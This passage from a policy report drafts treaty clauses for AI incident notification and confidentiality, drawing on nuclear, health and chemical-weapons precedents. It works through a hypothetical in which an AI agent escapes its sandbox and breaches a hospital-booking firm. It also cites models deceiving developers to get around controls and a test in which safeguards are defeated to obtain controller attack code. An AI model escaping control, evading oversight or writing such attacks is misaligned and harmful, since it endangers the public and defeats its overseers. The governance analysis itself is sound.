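| Follow-up | Updates at suitable intervals; prompt answers to affected states where practicable | Continuing reports; an initial reply to the WHO's questions within 24 hours |
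| Protection | Confidentiality for information given in confidence | Limits on other states' travel and trade measures |

The notification rules for disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents would both need changes to fit AI. Governments usually hear of an outbreak from hospitals and of a reactor accident from an operator they already supervise closely. When an AI model escapes its developer's control, the developer's engineers are likely to know first, and they may work for a company with no regulator. As with notices of planned training runs, the treaty clause therefore needs a matching national law that requires developers to report. The treaty deadline should run from when the developer learns of the incident, because otherwise a government could delay notifying other states by keeping its regulator slow.

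### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Soviet authorities evacuated the neighbouring city of Pripyat the next day but did not warn other countries. On 28 April, according to a timeline in The Spokesman-Review, monitoring stations in Sweden detected radioactive particles, diplomats pressed Moscow for information, and Soviet television confirmed the accident that evening. The announcement, quoted by UPI (1986), mentioned a damaged reactor, aid for those affected and a government commission, but not the time of the accident or the amount of radiation released.

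Governments adopted the convention on 26 September, five months after the explosion. It needed the consent of only three states to take effect, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave theirs by signing on the first day (United Nations Treaty Series, 1986). It entered into force a month later.

Stephen Burns, then a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives three reasons for this speed in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018). Negotiators postponed the harder argument about reactor safety standards. They could also draw on voluntary guidelines that IAEA experts had written after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island. Finally, they chose extremely flexible wording, so joining required little of governments.

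The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires notification when an accident meets several conditions. The accident must involve a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a waste site or the transport of nuclear fuel. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to. The release must have crossed a border, or be able to, and it "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The state concerned must then notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith". Each party must keep a contact point available at all times.

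The state where an accident happens judges its significance for other states, and the convention gives no outside body the power to decide that the accident meets these conditions. Burns therefore wonders whether the Soviet Union would have reported Chernobyl even if the convention had been in force. Carlton Stoiber, a nuclear lawyer whom Burns quotes, complains of "weasel words" that let a state choose what to do and what to reveal. Despite these weaknesses, the convention has 136 parties, four of them international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

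### Fukushima and a cloud that nobody claimed

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. According to the IAEA's timeline (2011), the agency contacted the Japanese regulator 95 minutes after the earthquake, before receiving any official notice. The first Japanese message to mention Fukushima Daiichi arrived almost four hours after the earthquake. That is a respectable time for a country in the middle of a natural disaster, and Japan sent more than 950 messages by early June.

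But Japan supplied this information under Article 3, which says only that states "may" notify others of accidents outside the main definition, so even an accident of this size did not lead to a notice under the binding duty. A government can share information without conceding that its accident threatens its neighbours. This made little practical difference here because Japan cooperated.

The convention faced a harder test in September and October 2017, when stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked 43 states in the region, and none reported an event that could explain it. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) found that ruthenium in an air filter from Vienna matched spent fuel from a Russian-designed civilian reactor. Together with atmospheric modelling,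 this pointed to the Mayak reprocessing plant in the southern Urals. Russia repeatedly denied that Mayak was involved.

European nuclear regulators asked their Russian counterpart about taking measurements on site but received no positive answer, according to *2017*, a statement by the regulators' group ENSREG. An international commission met twice without agreeing on the source. Russia also had a possible legal defence under the notification trigger. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA found concentrations far below those that would require protective action, so Russia could have admitted the release and still argued that it had no safety significance abroad.

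Neighbouring states can detect a nuclear accident because radioactive material leaves traces in the air. When an AI model breaks into a foreign network, the clearest traces may be in the developer's logs. Other states would be less able to detect AI incidents, so a notification clause that relies on the host state's judgment would work less well than it has for nuclear accidents.

### How the health regulations remove some discretion

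SARS, a new respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report it to the WHO until 11 February 2003. The international health regulations at the time required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments rewrote the regulations in 2005 to cover any event that might become a "public health emergency of international concern", whatever its cause. The new version entered into force in 2007 and has 196 parties.

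Annex 2 of the regulations contains a decision instrument, a flow chart that officials apply to each event:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A state must notify the WHO if it answers yes to any two of the questions. This duty can arise before the state knows the cause or before the disease has spread abroad. A single case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza requires a notice regardless of the questions. The instrument leaves room for judgment, but a government that gives implausible answers has to defend each one.

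The 24-hour deadline starts only once the state has assessed the event. Under a separate standard, national authorities should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. A government can therefore take three days after receiving such a report and still meet the deadline. This excludes any time before local doctors recognise the problem.

The regulations partly make up for this by letting the WHO use unofficial sources, such as news reports, doctors' messages and disease-alert websites. The WHO says that more than 60 per cent of initial outbreak reports come from such sources. It can ask the state concerned to verify a report, and the state must send an initial reply within 24 hours. If the state refuses the WHO's offer to work together on the event, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments when the risk justifies it. An AI secretariat could use the same power to follow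 up reports from security researchers, victims and whistleblowers.

### Measured delays and COVID-19

In a 2010 study of outbreaks that the WHO had verified, Emily Chan and colleagues found that the median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days in 1996 to about 14 in 2009. The improvement began before the new regulations, and internet reporting probably explains some of it.

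Long delays still occur at stages that a stricter notification deadline would not speed up. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa probably began in Guinea in December 2013, but the WHO announced it only on 23 March 2014, soon after a laboratory had identified the virus. Guinea could not have reported the outbreak earlier because its doctors had not recognised it. The WHO then took until 8 August to declare an international emergency.

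Information about COVID-19 came faster at first, but not through the official channel. On 30 December 2019, the health authorities in Wuhan sent local hospitals urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. The notices leaked, and the next day the WHO learned of the outbreak from a public bulletin in Wuhan and a report on ProMED, an online alert service. It asked China for verification on 1 January and received information on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit. China did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January, and the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January.

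The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed these events for the WHO, concluded in May 2021 that the alert system was far too slow. It thought the WHO could have declared the emergency when its committee first met on 22 January, and it criticised the many governments that waited through February before acting. The two-day delay in China's first reply was therefore a fairly small part of the failure. Later information on how the virus spread mattered more, which is a reason to give follow-up reports their own deadlines.

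The panel wanted the WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's prior approval. The amendments that governments adopted in June 2024, in force for most parties since 19 September 2025, do not give it this power. They require states to apply the four questions to clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, and they create a "pandemic emergency" as a higher level of alarm. Each state must also designate an authority to coordinate implementation, with help from a new committee of parties. The amendments keep the 24-hour rule and add no penalty for breaking it. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

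### How other states punish a report

A government that reports an outbreak can lose money within days. After Mexico reported cases of a new H1N1 influenza in 2009, several countries restricted travel or banned Mexican pork, although people do not catch influenza by eating pork. Dunia Rassy and Richard Smith estimated that Mexico lost almost a million foreign visitors and about 2.8 billion dollars in tourism. Some of that loss was due to fear of the disease rather than official restrictions.

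South Africa had a similar experience with the Omicron variant of COVID-19. It reported the variant to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and by 26 November the United Kingdom, the EU and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. The South African foreign ministry complained that the restrictions punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. A country with weaker laboratories would have faced them later or not at all.

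The health regulations are meant to prevent this. Extra measures must have a scientific basis, and a state that significantly disrupts travel or trade must give the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. Many states ignore the rule. During the West African Ebola epidemic, nearly a quarter of WHO members imposed travel bans or other measures that the organisation had not recommended, according to a panel that reviewed its response.

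If a state reports an AI incident, other governments could ban its companies' models, and customers might move to a competitor whose failures are still secret. A treaty can't sensibly forbid every restriction, because blocking a faulty model may be the best way to stop the harm. But it can require governments to give reasons for a restriction and set an expiry date, and it can provide that a notice is not an admission of liability. Other parties could also agree to treat a concealed incident more severely than a reported one, which would give the host state a self-interested reason to report promptly.

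### Reporting proposals and rules for AI

Without an agreed channel between them, some governments have gone directly to AI companies. Singapore and several other countries asked frontier developers for more transparency and cooperation on AI-related threats, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026) reports that at a closed-door meeting in October, the countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report AI-driven attacks faster. A company that agrees to such a request can still choose which governments to tell.

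On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland. Interested countries would agree on incident categories and what information to share, then explore how to collect and exchange it securely. Wong wanted to identify the practical difficulties before considering a wider framework, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that the pilot would be voluntary and that the hosts promised expert talks but set no timetable.

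Wong took aviation as the model. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the state where an aircraft accident happens must quickly notify the states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the state where its operator is based. Each can then join the investigation and check similar aircraft. The investigation is meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Under an AI clause, notice could likewise go to the states where the AI model was developed, where its servers are and where it caused trouble.

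A pilot would also produce material for a treaty, much as the guidelines written after Three Mile Island did for the nuclear convention. But those guidelines remained voluntary until Chernobyl, so expert agreement may not be enough to produce a binding duty. The Paris Call's passages on shared alerts do not create a binding duty either.

In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. It defined an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework contains 29 criteria, most of them optional, for describing an event, such as its date, the type and severity of harm and the system involved. The framework makes reports from different countries easier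 to compare, but it does not require anyone to submit them.

The definition would be far too wide a trigger for urgent notices. The World Internet Conference, using data from the OECD's incident monitor, counted about 400 incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. At the 2024 rate, an emergency centre would receive almost 22 notices a day and would struggle to spot the important ones.

The EU has the most detailed binding deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Article 73 of its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in medical devices or recruitment, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 specifies how many days that allows.

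| Serious incident | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most capable general models (code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

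These are maximum times for a first report, which may be incomplete. The duty on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can impose fines under the Act from August 2026. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for most of them, and Article 73 would cover little in the meantime. The Act's current consolidated text will show whether the dates for Article 73 have changed.

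The two EU articles also don't oblige anyone to notify states outside the EU, such as Australia or Kenya, though national authorities must pass reports of serious incidents to the Commission. A treaty could use the same company reports and add a duty to forward them to other states. It would need shorter deadlines for some events, since five days is a long time for a copied model to remain uncontained.

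### Near misses and dangerous capabilities

An event can reveal a serious danger without harming anyone. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open while instruments misled the operators about the water level. The same fault had occurred earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the Beznau plant in Switzerland, where operators dealt with it in time. Davis-Besse had reported its event to the American regulator, but no one there was clearly responsible for warning other plants. Burns recounts that the regulator learned about Beznau only after the Three Mile Island accident.

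Industrialised countries approved a shared incident reporting system in 1981, which the IAEA now runs jointly with the OECD's nuclear agency. The system is not binding and is separate from the emergency convention. *Chernobyl*, a law review note on regulation after the 1986 accident, recommended amending the convention to also cover nuclear incidents short of an accident. Governments have kept the two systems separate for good practical reason, since an emergency notice must arrive quickly and may be rough, while a useful report on a near miss needs an investigation that can take weeks.

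Wong's pilot emphasises near misses, partly because they may fall outside existing reporting rules. At Bridgetown, Guterres also asked for more openness about near misses, saying that countries could learn from one another, Xinhua reports. Companies have begun to publish some cases. In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour, such as models evading oversight, and described six reports of "unexpected or concerning" conduct, according to AsiaOne. But OpenAI chooses what to include, and its competitors do not have to publish anything.

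The law can require developers to report a few such events. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to report if its model deceives it to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt. The developer normally has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

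Dangerous capabilities found in testing are harder to handle. Suppose evaluators discover that an unreleased model can find and exploit faults in the software that controls power grids. There has been no accident, and the developer may still be able to keep the model secure. Other governments still have reason to want to know, because another company may reach the same capability within months and grid operators need time to repair their software.

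A duty to report every worrying result would discourage developers from looking for such results. The duty should therefore apply only when a test that the treaty already requires produces an agreed result, so that developers cannot avoid it by testing less. The notice could state the type of capability, how confident the evaluators are and which defences need work, without explaining how to reproduce the capability. An initial deadline of seven days would usually be enough. If the model has escaped or been stolen, the urgent deadline should apply instead.

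### One escape under three triggers

Imagine a company in State A that is testing an unreleased AI agent. The model is within the treaty's scope, and national law requires the company to report escapes. The treaty might contain any of these triggers:

- Harm: "A Party shall forthwith notify affected States when it determines that an AI incident in its territory has caused, or is likely to cause, significant harm in another State."
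- Four questions: "A Party shall assess an AI event within 48 hours of receiving a report. It shall notify the Secretariat within 24 hours of the assessment if at least two answers are yes. Is the actual or potential harm serious? Is the event unusual? Could it affect another State? Could the same failure occur in other developers' models?"
- Listed event: "A Party shall notify the Secretariat and every State known to be affected within 24 hours after a developer in its territory becomes aware that a model has entered an outside computer system without authorisation, whether or not harm has occurred."

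| Hour | What happens | Harm | Four questions | Listed event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent exploits a fault in the test environment and reaches the internet | No notice | No notice | No notice |
| 3 | It enters the servers of a hospital-booking firm in State B, copies files and leaves an administrator account open | No notice | No notice | No notice; the developer does not know |
| 9 | An alarm goes off and engineers stop the agent | No notice | No notice | No notice |
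| 14 | Logs reveal the break-in | No notice | No notice | The 24 hours begin |
| 20 | The company reports to State A's regulator | The regulator sees only copied files and decides that harm is unlikely | The 48 hours begin | Clock running |
| 38 | Nothing new | No notice | Assessment continues | Notice due |
| 52 | Criminals find the open account and lock the booking system; hospitals cancel operations | Notice due only if State A connects the events and accepts that the harm is significant | Assessment continues | Update due if the treaty requires one |
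| 68 | The regulator finishes its assessment and answers yes to all four questions | As above | The 24 hours begin | Already notified |
| 92 | Nothing new | As above | Notice due | Already notified |
| 288 | State B's investigators trace the account to the agent | State A can hardly deny the link, but State B already knows | Already notified | Already notified |

Only the listed-event trigger guarantees a warning before the attack, with at least 14 hours for State B to tell the booking firm to close the account. An assessment using the four questions could also lead to a warning in time. If the regulator finished it by hour 24, notice would be due by hour 48, but the wording does not require the regulator to finish before hour 68. Under the harm trigger, State A could in good faith stay silent until a warning would no longer help.

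If the criminals had never found the account, the harm trigger would probably never have required a notice, but the other two deadlines would have been the same. If engineers had stopped the agent at hour 2, before it entered any outside system, the listed-event trigger would not have applied either. The four questions would still have required a notice, because the escape was unusual and could happen to other developers. A treaty should therefore use a short list of events for speed and the four questions for incidents not on the list.

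The core of a combined clause could read:

1. "Each Party shall by law require developers to report any event listed in Annex III to a national authority within 12 hours of becoming aware of it, and any other serious AI event within 48 hours."
2. "The Party shall notify the Secretariat and every State known to be affected within 24 hours after the developer becomes aware of a listed event. It shall assess other reported events by the questions in Annex III within 48 hours and, where they require a notice, send it within a further 24 hours."
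3. "The notice shall state, as far as known, the model and developer, what happened and when, the systems and States affected, whether the model is still operating, and how others can detect or stop it. The Party shall not delay the notice because information is missing, and shall send updates every 24 hours until the event is under control."
4. "If the Secretariat receives a credible report from another source, it may ask the Party concerned to verify it. The Party shall reply within 24 hours. If it does not, the Secretariat may alert other Parties."
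5. "A notice is not an admission of liability. A Party that restricts a model because of a notice shall give its reasons within 48 hours and shall review the restriction within 30 days."
6. "Parties shall report near misses and the test results listed in Annex III through a separate channel, within seven days for a first account and 60 days for a full one."

Annex III could start with four events: a model entering an outside system without authorisation, a model copying itself beyond its developer's control, the theft of a model's weights, and the use of a model in an attack that causes deaths or disables essential services. The 12-hour limit for developers leaves the government at least 12 hours to check the facts and write the notice. The government will sometimes report an event that proves harmless, so the secretariat should be able to close a case as quickly as it opens one.

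## Protecting secrets without emptying the duty to share

A government that must tell other states about an escaped model within 24 hours will want to know what it may withhold. States will not sign a treaty that requires them to disclose military plans or their companies' most valuable designs. But if the confidentiality clause is too broad, a government can withhold everything and still comply.

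This clause is harder to write for AI than for most subjects. Suppose evaluators find a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards and help break into computer networks. Other governments need the finding as a safety warning, but the developer regards the details as a trade secret because they reveal how its safeguards work. An intelligence service or a criminal may also want to use the method. By contrast, a report that a reactor valve tends to stick helps other operators and is of little use to a criminal.

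In June 2026, the US government treated a finding of this kind as a security matter. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, citing a possible way around their cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone, as the policy analysts Graylin and Rosenwasser recount. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, some people believe the order instead followed Anthropic's sharing of a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The order excluded foreign safety researchers as well as foreign attackers, and even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

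### Four grounds for withholding

| Ground | What it legitimately covers | What it should not cover |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Intelligence sources, military uses of a model, weak points in a state's defences | The fact that a model has escaped, or the rules for civilian developers |
| Commercial confidentiality | Training methods, source code, customer lists, product plans | Test results that show a danger to other people |
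| Personal data | Names and private details of victims, users, testers and whistleblowers | Totals, or the name of the company |
| Danger of misuse | Attack code, wording that defeats safeguards, steps towards a weapon | The type of danger, the systems at risk and how to protect them |

A treaty should list these grounds separately and make a government state which one it relies on, because each calls for a different remedy. Deleting names usually protects personal data with little downside. A training method may lose its commercial value within a year or two, so protection for it can expire. The danger of misuse often falls sharply once engineers repair the fault. National security is the hardest ground for outsiders to test.

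Nuclear security offers a precedent for handling information that could be misused. The IAEA guide *NSS No. 23-G Security of Nuclear Information* advises states to identify, classify and secure information that could help someone plan a malicious act with nuclear material.

### Nuclear safety: national law decides

Under the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), parties with nuclear power plants report on how they keep those plants safe, and the other parties review the reports at regular meetings. Article 27 leaves each party's secrecy laws untouched, including those that protect personal data, intellectual property, commercial secrets, national security and the physical protection of nuclear sites. If a party shares information it identifies as protected, the others must keep it confidential and use it only for the purpose for which they received it. The debates at these meetings are also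 confidential, but the parties must publish an agreed summary of the issues and conclusions.

Closed debates probably make it easier for regulators to admit problems to each other. The weakness of Article 27 is that each state decides what its own law protects. A government could withhold much more by passing a sweeping secrecy law, and the article provides no way to challenge that.

Governments became much more open than the convention requires. For the 2014 review meeting, 36 countries and Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, published their reports. By July 2017, all 78 countries that were parties at that year's meeting had done so, along with Euratom, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention* (2017). But this took two decades, and AI developers compete across borders far more directly than nuclear power plants do, so an AI treaty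 should not count on the same goodwill.

### Chemical weapons: classes of secrecy

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects private factories as well as military sites, so it needs detailed rules for handling secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets the organisation ask only for the minimum information it needs. Staff see confidential material only if their work requires it, and their secrecy agreements last for five years after they leave. The most sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the inspected site.

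The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) sets three classes of information. Leaking "restricted" information would be prejudicial, leaking "protected" information could cause substantial damage, and leaking "highly protected" information could cause serious damage. The state that supplies the information chooses its class, but two rules keep that choice from defeating the duty to share. A state may not use confidentiality "to conceal non-compliance", and no classification can block reports that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires all parties to receive.

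An AI treaty should copy both rules, but not the OPCW's policy that a classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a limit. The OPCW cannot lower a classification without that state's written consent. A special commission hears disputes over breaches of confidentiality, but it is not tasked with deciding whether a state has classified too much. The OPCW also accepts no liability if its staff leak a secret. AI developers would strongly object to that rule if an inspectorate held copies of their models, because nobody can recall stolen weights. Inspectors should therefore test models on the developer's premises or at a national institute and take away only the results.

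### Security exceptions that a state judges for itself

Powerful governments will probably ask to use the wording of Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Paragraph (a) lets a state withhold any information whose disclosure "it considers contrary to its essential security interests". Paragraph (b) lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, but only in listed circumstances, such as war or another "emergency in international relations".

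WTO disputes have tested how far others can review such a judgment. In 2019 a panel ruled on Ukraine's complaint about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia to Central Asia. The panel rejected Russia's argument that it had no power to examine a security claim. It decided for itself that an emergency existed, then ruled for Russia under a lenient test, which required only that Russia had identified its security interests in good faith and that the restrictions were a plausible way to protect them.

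In 2020 a panel applied the same test to Saudi Arabia's dispute with Qatar. It accepted measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but found that refusing to prosecute a pirate channel had no plausible connection with security. In December 2022 panels rejected the United States' security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because the tensions it cited did not amount to an emergency. The United States, which denies that panels can review such claims, appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which had no members, so the rulings never took effect.

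These rulings relied heavily on the circumstances listed in paragraph (b). Paragraph (a), on information, has no such list, so a treaty that copied it would leave little to review except good faith. Drafters who have to accept the phrase "it considers" should add a list of subjects, such as intelligence sources and military operations, and name some facts that no party may withhold. Excluding security matters from the treaty altogether would avoid disputes over the exception, but the treaty would then not require parties to share any information about those matters.

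### Five drafting devices and what they cost

| Device | How it could work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers of recipients | A few cleared experts see the details, all governments receive a warning, and the public receives a short account | States outside the expert group may resent it |
| Summaries in place of raw data | The host state describes the result without the code or training method | Readers lose details that engineers need and cannot check the result |
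| Reasons for withholding | The state lists each missing item and the ground | Reasons can become standard phrases, and a precise one may reveal the secret |
| Review by a cleared third party | An approved expert reads the item and reports whether the ground applies | Delay, and one more person for spies to target |
| Limits on use | Recipients may use the information only to reduce risk and apply the treaty | Misuse is hard to detect, and a regulator may be unable to punish violations it learns about |

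Tiered access is worth some resentment because the chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. If each government independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a document, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5 per cent with five recipients and 63 per cent with a hundred. All parties should therefore receive only information that would do little harm if leaked. The cleared group should include experts from countries without frontier developers.

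A clause could combine the devices:

1. "A Party may withhold information required by this Convention only on a ground listed in Annex IV, and only as far as that ground requires. It shall send the rest on time, list each withheld item and its ground, and summarise the item where possible."
2. "No Party may withhold the fact that a notifiable event has occurred, the type of danger, the systems at risk or known protective measures, or use confidentiality to conceal a breach."
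3. "At another Party's request, a reviewer from a standing list of cleared experts shall examine a withheld item within ten days and report only whether the ground applies. For national security, the Party may instead give the reviewer a written explanation signed by a minister."
4. "Recipients shall protect confidential information and use it only to assess or reduce risks and to apply this Convention. Confidentiality on commercial grounds ends after two years unless the Party renews it with reasons."

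The second sentence of paragraph 3 is a concession, since neither the United States nor China is likely to show military secrets to a foreign reviewer. A dishonest minister could sign a false explanation, but it would be a specific statement that later evidence could disprove, which is more than the WTO wording on information requires. Governments should clear the reviewers in advance. The OPCW gives a state at least 30 days' notice before a staff member gains access to confidential information about it, and a similar wait after an AI incident would be far too long.

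### The antitrust lawsuit

Companies also worry about competition law when they share information with each other. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, arguing that this was an illegal agreement among competitors that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

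The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and American courts generally require more than evidence that competitors acted alike. The case is also about the pace of development rather than the exchange of safety findings, but it gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious about both. The training-run notice proposed earlier would include the run's start date and the model's expected capabilities, which a competitor would like to know.

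Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman thought work could begin without one. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies, because they could use it to collude (Huamani).

A treaty can avoid much of this dispute by requiring companies to report to governments instead of to each other. A developer that sends a test result to its regulator because a statute requires it has not made an agreement with a competitor. The regulator can then pass on the warning without revealing the launch date. Engineers at different companies may still need to talk directly during an emergency, and a narrow exemption could cover that. One precedent is the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which let companies exchange technical signs of cyberattacks and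 ways to defend against them but did not permit price-fixing.

The treaty could require each party to provide by law that "sharing safety information under this Convention does not in itself breach competition law". The provision would expressly exclude prices, customers, release dates and agreements to limit development. In the United States, Congress would almost certainly have to legislate. The exclusion would answer part of Hawley's objection, but it would leave companies that wanted to agree on a joint slowdown without protection.

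### The unpublished American testing framework

The White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release around the start of August 2026 but did not publish it. The campaign group Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text, the names of participating companies and the framework's legal basis, then sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's view that the government is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies may release products.

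The government refused to release the key documents despite a September agreement with the group, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the letter of 30 October and the accompanying index. The government withheld all 30 records, 60 pages in total, and said it could not release any part separately. Twenty-eight of the records identify "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release, and the government says it derived their names from confidential customer lists. The other two are the seven-page framework and a draft executive order.

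A duty to give reasons may achieve little on its own, as the index shows. The index lists titles, dates, page counts and legal grounds, but a reader still cannot tell what the framework requires or which models it covers. Commercial confidentiality is a reasonable ground for withholding customers' names. It is much harder to see why every line of a framework for releasing civilian products should be secret. For that document, the government cited national security, the 2015 cybersecurity act and the protection of internal deliberations, not commercial confidentiality.

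The secrecy also affects other governments. Conner notes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders do not know whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American developer might be unable to let a foreign institute test a model even if both wanted to. An AI treaty should therefore require parties to publish their rules on releasing civilian models, including any limits on foreign testing, and allow secrecy only for technical details that would help an attacker.

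Even test results may be subject to export controls. According to the legal forum Just Security, how these controls apply to models' outputs, such as text and code, is a largely unaddressed problem. A party's own law could forbid it to send a transcript that the treaty requires. The treaty should oblige each party to authorise such transfers to cleared recipients in advance.

### One finding for three groups of recipients

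Suppose State A's safety institute tests a model that a company plans to release in six weeks. Testers use wording that defeats the model's safeguards and get it to write working attack code against an industrial controller common in water-treatment plants. The model produces working code in 21 of 60 attempts. The controller's manufacturer did not know about the flaw that the code exploits, and one of State A's naval bases uses the same equipment.

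The cleared group consists of named experts at the treaty secretariat and five national institutes.

| Part of the finding | Cleared group | All parties | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Full test report | The model can write working attacks on one make of water controller | An unreleased model has shown a serious cyberattack capability |
| Success rate | 21 of 60, with a log of each attempt | 21 of 60 | 21 of 60, after the repair |
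| Wording that defeats the safeguards | Available to read at State A's institute; no copies | General type of method | Nothing |
| Attack code | Available to read at State A's institute; no copies | Nothing | Nothing |
| Controller | Exact flaw | Make, versions and how to isolate it from the internet | Make, versions and repair instructions, after the repair |
| Training computation | Exact estimate | A range | "Above the treaty threshold" |
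| Testers' names | Withheld as personal data | Withheld as personal data | Withheld as personal data |
| Use at the naval base | "One item withheld: national security" | "One item withheld: national security" | Nothing |

The manufacturer would learn the exact flaw and receive enough of the code to repair it, but nothing about how the company trained the model. The cleared group and all parties would receive their versions within seven days. The public would learn the remaining details once a repair was available, or after 90 days if the manufacturer had not produced one. Software researchers often use a similar deadline to stop manufacturers from delaying repairs indefinitely.

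With this information, a government could have its water plants disconnect the controllers in the first week. It could not repeat the test itself, but it could ask the cleared experts whether the logs supported State A's account. The version sent to all parties carries the greatest risk, because an attacker who obtained it would know which product to examine. State A could reduce that risk by leaving out the make, but then other governments would not know which equipment to protect.

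Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. In its public notice after the repair, State A should therefore state which attack no longer works and which tests the model has passed, without declaring the model safe.

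## Review, compliance and enforcement

Clear rules on notices, reports, incidents and secrecy let other governments show that a party has breached the treaty. The treaty must also specify who responds and how. Most framework conventions rely on a non-compliance procedure, the treaty's own process for dealing with a party that fails to meet its obligations. It usually starts with advice and help, and some procedures allow penalties later.

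| Instrument, from mild to strong | What happens | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion at the conference of the parties | Governments raise a problem at a regular meeting | Council of Europe AI convention | Nobody has to act on it |
| Peer review | Other governments question a party about its report | Convention on Nuclear Safety | Reviewers can only recommend |
| Expert compliance committee | A small standing body looks into a case and advises | Paris Agreement | It needs the party's cooperation |
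| Loss of privileges | The parties suspend votes, funding or trading rights | Chemical Weapons Convention | The state may not value what it loses |
| Trade measures | Other parties stop trading in certain goods | CITES, against states that repeatedly fail to report | They also cost the countries that impose them |
| Courts | Judges or arbitrators give a binding ruling | The ICJ's whaling judgment | Cases take years and need the state's consent to jurisdiction |

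The order is approximate, since a judgment that only declares a breach may hurt a state less than losing a subsidy. The effect of losing privileges varies most. In April 2008 the compliance body of the Kyoto Protocol barred Greece from emissions trading because its system for counting emissions was inadequate. Greece repaired the system and regained its rights that November. In April 2021 the members of the OPCW voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, after investigators found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. Syria still did not fully account for its stocks while Bashar al-Assad remained in power.

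### Peer review of nuclear safety

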